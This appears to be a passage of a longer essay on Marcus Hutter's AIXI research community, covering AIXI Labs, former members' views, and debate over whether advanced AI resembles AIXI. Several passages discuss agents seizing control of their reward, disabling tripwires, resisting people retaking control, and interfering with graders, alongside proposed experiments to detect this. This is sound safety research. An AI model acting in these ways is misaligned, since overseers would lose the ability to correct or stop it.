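On July 28, 2025, Hutter announced a website for researchers interested in Solomonoff induction and AIXI (Hutter 2025, *AIT&ML Community Hub (live now) -and- Online&InPerson Symposium soon (30-31 July)*). Cole Wyeth, a University of Waterloo researcher who had written several papers with Hutter, helped set it up. More students were asking Hutter to supervise them than he could take on, so he wanted the hub to connect them with other senior researchers. He also hoped to hold more regular meetings and perhaps fund some independent researchers. The mathematician Boumediene Hamzi planned a reading group on the 2024 textbook.

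The hub offers some of what a university group does, such as meetings and introductions to possible mentors, but it cannot award doctorates. Anyone can follow its work without committing years to the subject, so it may reach more people than the Canberra group did but train fewer of them in depth.

It launched two days before a symposium on algorithmic information theory and machine learning at Imperial College London. Algorithmic information theory is the study of information in terms of program length, and includes Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's predictor. Hutter organised the symposium with Hamzi and Kamaludin Dingle, following one at the Alan Turing Institute in 2022.

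The third symposium, set for July 27–29, 2026, in Oxford, added AI safety and embedded agency to the topics, and Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar joined the organisers (Hamzi, 2026, *3rd Symposium on Machine Learning and Algorithmic Information Theory*). According to the announcement, *third symposium on ait and ml ai safety applications*, the earlier meetings had attracted mostly academics who studied the theory or its use in machine learning. The organisers now also invited people working on how an AI's goals generalise to new situations.

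This network is still active in Australia. In November 2025, Hutter gave two lectures on universal AI at the Sydney institute, and Wyeth lectured there on Solomonoff induction and reflective oracles.

### AIXI Labs

Wyeth also founded AIXI Labs, a non-profit in London that does AI safety research based on the theory, and is its executive director. Hutter is its research director and Ebtekar its founding research scientist. Hutter lists the organisation under his news for 2025, but the public announcement includes an invitation to the Oxford symposium, so it probably dates from the first half of 2026. Hutter's homepage still lists his post at DeepMind.

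AIXI Labs has grants from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and from the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs. Wyeth has separate support from "CG", presumably the foundation Coefficient Giving. According to AISI, the Alignment Project has £27 million in total, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It received more than 800 applications in its first round and announced 60 grantees.

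The founders believe that reinforcement-learning agents with long horizons come to resemble AIXI as they grow more powerful. They concede that this claim needs a more rigorous basis, and one commenter on the announcement saw little reason to think it holds for real systems. Wyeth makes the more modest claim that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to express the problem of aligning a superintelligence. The founders think that theories that assume an agent can always recover leave out the central difficulty of how it should generalise when some mistakes are permanent.

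The programme has two main strands. If aligning a superintelligence is very hard, the founders want scientists to recognise this early enough to support a pause in development. They plan to prove limits on what safety methods can achieve, and to train models that misbehave in ways the theory predicts. If alignment is easier and there is somewhat more time, they want to develop safeguards that AI companies could adopt, drawing on Michael Cohen's cautious versions of AIXI.

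An organisation that sets out to strengthen the case for a danger may be tempted to overlook evidence against it. The founders promise to publish contrary findings, and they distinguish their own beliefs from the scientific community's understanding. An honest researcher cannot expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction. Someone who puts the risk at 30% might run a study that will either raise the estimate to 60% or lower it to 20%. They must then give the first result a one in four chance, because $0.25\times 60\%+0.75\times 20\%=30\%$. The founders do expect other scientists to come to see more clearly whatever risk there is. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't show which way the evidence will point.

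They also blame the neglect of algorithmic information theory for how little academic learning theory explains about modern neural networks. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title. They list several open questions, including how limits on computation affect the preference for simple hypotheses and how an agent should reason about itself as it improves.

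In replies to comments, members of the organisation discussed MC-AIXI-LLM, an agent that would use a language model to approximate AIXI. They don't intend to make language models more like AIXI through reinforcement learning, and expect to argue against doing so. Wyeth has moved towards more direct safety research because he now thinks superintelligence may arrive soon. He admits that his earlier view of the limits of language models did not predict events well.

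When the core team of three announced AIXI Labs, four fellows were working with them. One of the fellows, Yegon Kim, is probably the Kim who proposed the model-free agent AIQI with Lee. A summary on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, labelled as AI-generated, describes quarterly fellowships in London, mainly for people at doctoral level, with a stipend of about £5,000 to £10,000. AIXI Labs has also advertised for a research scientist, at £120,000 to £160,000 a year, to test whether agents built on language models show the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour that the theory predicts. According to the advertisement, the scientist would have to build the organisation's experimental research almost from scratch.

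## What former members and critics say the theory contributed

AIXI Labs depends on the belief that AIXI is a good guide to advanced AI. Former members of the Canberra group disagree about this. Leike, who discussed the theory in two long interviews, kept only part of it, while Hutter still makes large claims for it.

### Leike's account

In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike says he became interested in AGI and its safety around 2012, when he was a master's student working on software verification and reading online about what to do with his career. He came across AIXI after that. Deep learning had not yet taken off and nobody knew how to build AGI, so he was excited to find a precise model he could prove things about.

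In 2019 he still thought AIXI was a helpful picture of an advanced learning agent, which learns a model of the world and uses it to plan for the long run. He added that if reinforcement learning is the right way to state the problem of AGI, AIXI proves that a solution can exist. He regretted getting lost in technical details that matter for publishing papers but "don't transfer as much in the analogy".

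Leike also said he turned to experiments because DeepMind's Atari-playing agent and its Go program AlphaGo convinced him that deep reinforcement learning was promising, yet almost no theory covered it. The existing guarantees apply when a program stores a separate value for every state, but they can fail when it estimates values with a formula. Leike said they can fail even with only two states.

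In a standard example, every reward is 0, state 1 always leads to state 2, and the program estimates their values as $w$ and $2w$. The correct answer is $w=0$. If the program learns only from visits to state 1, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.1, each update replaces $w$ with

$$w+0.1\,(0.95\times 2w-w)=1.09\,w,$$

so any initial error grows more than 5,000-fold in 100 updates. Engineers can often adjust such methods until they work, but the theory could not tell Leike when they would. With agents that already existed, he could run experiments and make gradual progress on safety.

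Leike gave a similar account in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, March 2018). He said that he had learned a lot from Hutter and had gone to Oxford after his doctorate to concentrate on theory. He had since decided that experiments were more valuable, partly because few people were doing them and partly because he found theoretical work on safety harder.

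Leike worked at DeepMind during both interviews, and in the earlier one he was encouraging machine-learning researchers to join its safety team, so he had a reason to favour experiments. But he also had a reason to defend his own thesis, so his admission that many of its details were of little use later is more convincing than his praise for his former supervisor.

### Everitt and Catt

Everitt has also moved to another framework. UCL ELLIS (2022), a machine-learning group at University College London, announced a talk in August 2022 in which he would argue that causality is a useful formal framework for reasoning about AI risk. His topics included incentives, side effects and the manipulation of people's preferences. He was then leading a small DeepMind team on causal methods, so he was recommending his own research. According to his biography in the announcement, he wrote the first doctoral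 thesis devoted entirely to AGI safety, under Hutter. This suggests that Canberra gave him an early chance to work on safety full time, but it is not Everitt's own assessment of AIXI's value.

Catt defends the theory more directly. According to *Mathematical Approaches to AI Safety*, a listener's undated notes on one of his talks, he said that researchers would ideally run experiments on AGI, but since it does not exist yet, the next best thing is a mathematical model of how optimal systems will act. Catt was working at DeepMind, and his doctorate was on this model. His argument resembles Leike's reason for choosing AIXI in 2012, and it weakens as the systems available for experiments become more capable.

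### Hutter's claims and his 2024 talk

Hutter has long presented the theory as a definition of what AI research is trying to build. In February 2020, on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Universal Artificial Intelligence, AIXI, and AGI*, he claimed that a single equation can describe intelligence. For a November 2025 seminar hosted by AIML, a machine-learning institute in Adelaide, he wrote that the theory "reduces all conceptual AI problems to pure computational questions" (AIML, 2025).

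Hutter's fullest public statement on safety is a 2024 keynote, which Wikipedia's article on him places at the first workshop on AI safety in Sydney. The forum thread *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter* has a transcript. Hutter told the audience that he had started because everyone talked about intelligent systems without defining intelligence. He said AIXI was the first model of artificial superintelligence (ASI) that researchers could study rigorously, and possibly still the only one. He dated the theory back 25 years and the safety work back 10 to 15 years, to between about 2009 and 2014, which fits the publication of Ring and Orseau's paper on delusion boxes in 2011.

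Most of the talk covered remedies that the group had already published, including giving an agent only negative rewards so that it prefers to stop once it is superhuman. He saw this as having an advantage over a tripwire, a built-in mechanism for stopping the agent, because a clever agent could disable a tripwire. A year later, his paper with Wyeth showed that the agent's incentive to stop depends on how one interprets the missing probability in AIXI's predictions.

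Hutter's view of wireheading seems to have changed. In 2012 he guessed that a robot with AIXI for a brain would probably not hack its own reward. In the 2024 talk, according to a forum member's summary, he cited a theorem that an unconstrained AGI would inevitably do so. He then invited doctoral students to prove or disprove his conjecture that such an agent would still protect itself and acquire resources. The forum member guessed instead that it would shrink to a simple loop that triggers the reward and needs almost nothing. Hutter's conjecture fits the argument he made with Cohen and Osborne in 2022 that an agent in control of its reward has a reason to stop anyone from taking back that control.

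He also told the audience that AIXI was provably the most intelligent agent in a reasonable sense, and that nobody had found a hole in the definition. In a 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter had called Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective". The two statements are compatible, because AIXI by construction has the highest score under whichever universal prior is used to define it. But a listener who did not know the 2015 paper would have overestimated what the theorem proves. Hutter has more at stake in the theory than anyone else. His new textbook appeared in 2024, and he later became research director of AIXI Labs.

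### Memory, selection and earlier worries

Leike's two interviews also show how hard it is to date a change of mind from memory. He later gave DeepMind's Atari results and AlphaGo as reasons for leaving theory, but both came before he chose to continue with it. The Atari results appeared in *Nature* in 2015, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Leike signed his thesis in November 2016, and by his 2018 account he chose Oxford to do more theory. The results may have taken time to persuade him, or the move to DeepMind may have mattered more than he remembered.

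Interviews are as selective as the career records. The Future of Life Institute and 80,000 Hours, the career-advice organisation behind the 2018 interview, both want more people to work on AI risk, and they interviewed Leike because he worked on it.

Even honest interviews with every former member could give the group too much credit. Suppose ten students join, eight of them, like Leike, already worried about advanced AI, and nine are worried when they leave. In a survey, 90% of leavers would say they were worried, although the group had changed only one mind. To measure the group's effect, researchers would need to know what each student thought on arrival and compare the students with people who had similar worries but studied elsewhere.

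Documents written at the time are more reliable on this point. In his 2016 thesis, Leike thanks fellow students who encouraged his reading of blogs on AI risk. This suggests that the students strengthened a concern he already had, which is different from learning something from AIXI's equations.

### How *From AGI to ASI* uses the theory

A published argument is better evidence than a recollection that the theory is still used, because readers can check what the theory contributes to the argument. Genewein and colleagues wrote the June 2026 report *From AGI to ASI* at Google DeepMind. Four of its fourteen authors, Legg, Hutter, Orseau and Wyeth, had already published on universal agents with members of Hutter's circle and so had a stake in the theory's reputation.

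Legg-Hutter intelligence gives the report a continuous scale, on which human-level AGI and superintelligence are regions without exact borders. The report states that its use of the measure "is not literal", and its working description of superintelligence is instead a comparison with people. A superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

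Besides marking the top of the scale, AIXI supports an argument that current methods might reach ASI without hitting a fundamental theoretical barrier. Work on Self-AIXI and AIQI suggests that a good enough predictor can do most of what AIXI does. Training a large network to predict varied data can be seen as a limited approximation of universal compression, which leaves explicit planning as the remaining ingredient. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. One reason for caution is Li and Teng's theorem that a network whose predictions are nearly perfect on average can still fail badly in rare environments.

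The theory is the main support for the report's argument about theoretical barriers, but the forecasts and the four proposed routes to ASI do not depend on it. For the forecasts, the authors multiply yearly growth in hardware performance per dollar (1.5 times), spending (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times) to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective computing power would increase ten billion times in a decade. The overview of Universal AI takes up about four of some forty pages, and the authors tell readers they can skip its more technical parts.

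Genewein and colleagues concede that Universal AI is not the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not provide instructions for building a combustion engine. The comparison overstates AIXI's value as a benchmark. Thermodynamics limits an engine that works between 600 and 300 kelvin to 50% efficiency, and an engineer can measure how far a real engine falls short. Nobody can measure how far a language model falls short of AIXI, because AIXI's score can't be computed.

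### Whether advanced AI comes to resemble AIXI

AIXI Labs claims that powerful long-horizon agents come to resemble AIXI. The best argument for this is that such agents must learn from a single history, generalise to situations they have never met, and avoid mistakes they cannot undo, while methods with efficient worst-case guarantees work only in much simpler worlds. The founders think that today's systems, which use learned shortcuts to handle problems that are intractable in the worst case, already look more like AIXI than like textbook reinforcement learning. In the discussion of their announcement, one defender called language models the best known approximation of AIXI.

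A commenter on the announcement accepts that one can define a series of agents that converge to AIXI, but sees little reason to think that the systems developers train will follow such a path. Reward is the quantity to maximise in AIXI's problem, while in practice developers use it to convey what they want. The commenter thinks advanced AI has to solve something closer to an assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's goal but has to infer it from what the person does.

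Suppose a robot files some papers, and thinks there is a 70% chance that its owner wanted them filed and a 30% chance that the owner wanted them thrown away. The owner presses a button with probability 0.9 if filing was right and 0.1 if it was wrong. When the owner presses it, the robot's confidence rises to

$$\frac{0.7\times 0.9}{0.7\times 0.9+0.3\times 0.1}\approx 0.95.$$

If the robot presses the button itself, the press is equally likely in both cases, so the robot's confidence stays at 70%. Taking over the button benefits an agent whose goal is to get button presses, but an agent whose goal is to do what its owner wants only loses a source of information.

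On this view, the 2022 argument that advanced agents will seize control of their reward is unsurprising, because it concerns agents for which reward never had to communicate what people want. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discussed assistance games, but the commenter objects that they relied on a rough analogy with AIXI, which does not solve such games. People understand that their senses and nerves stand between them and the world, and they still learn what others want. The commenter adds that developers train models on human text and then on separate episodes with a fairly secure reward because this conveys their wishes reasonably well, and that they would move to longer tasks only if the signal still conveyed those wishes. *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, a separate comment on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that AIXI cares about the future directly, whereas a safe system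 should care about it only through what people now want.

The defenders can accept that reward is a form of teaching. AIXI Labs says the central problem is how to teach an agent to act for people without letting it corrupt the teaching. But training can strengthen behaviour that developers never intended, as it did with the boat-racing agent. The commenter would reply that developers have a reason to repair or abandon a method with this fault because it no longer conveys what they want, but that assumes developers notice the fault in time.

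Some defenders have become more willing to specify where AIXI fails. LessWrong's index page, *AIXI*, lists a January 2025 post by Wyeth entitled "Rebuttals for ~all criticisms of AIXI". Three months later, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove some of the failures that critics had described informally. The index page makes a modest case for AIXI, comparing it to the perfect rolling sphere of physics, which is unrealistic but helps students understand harder cases. The commenter's objection doesn't undermine that case, which doesn't depend on real systems turning into AIXI.

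The commenter has the better argument about models trained on short tasks with well-protected rewards. For agents that work for months and receive many rewards along the way, the question is open. Researchers could help answer it by training a series of models with the same method and safety training, giving each longer tasks than the last. They would ask each model what its developers wanted, then give it a chance to raise its score by interfering with the grader. If the models described the intention correctly but interfered more often as their tasks grew longer and their abilities improved, the defenders' claim would become more likely. If interference became rarer even where it would raise their scores and seemed safe from detection, that would support the commenter. Interference caused by misunderstanding the task would not support either side.
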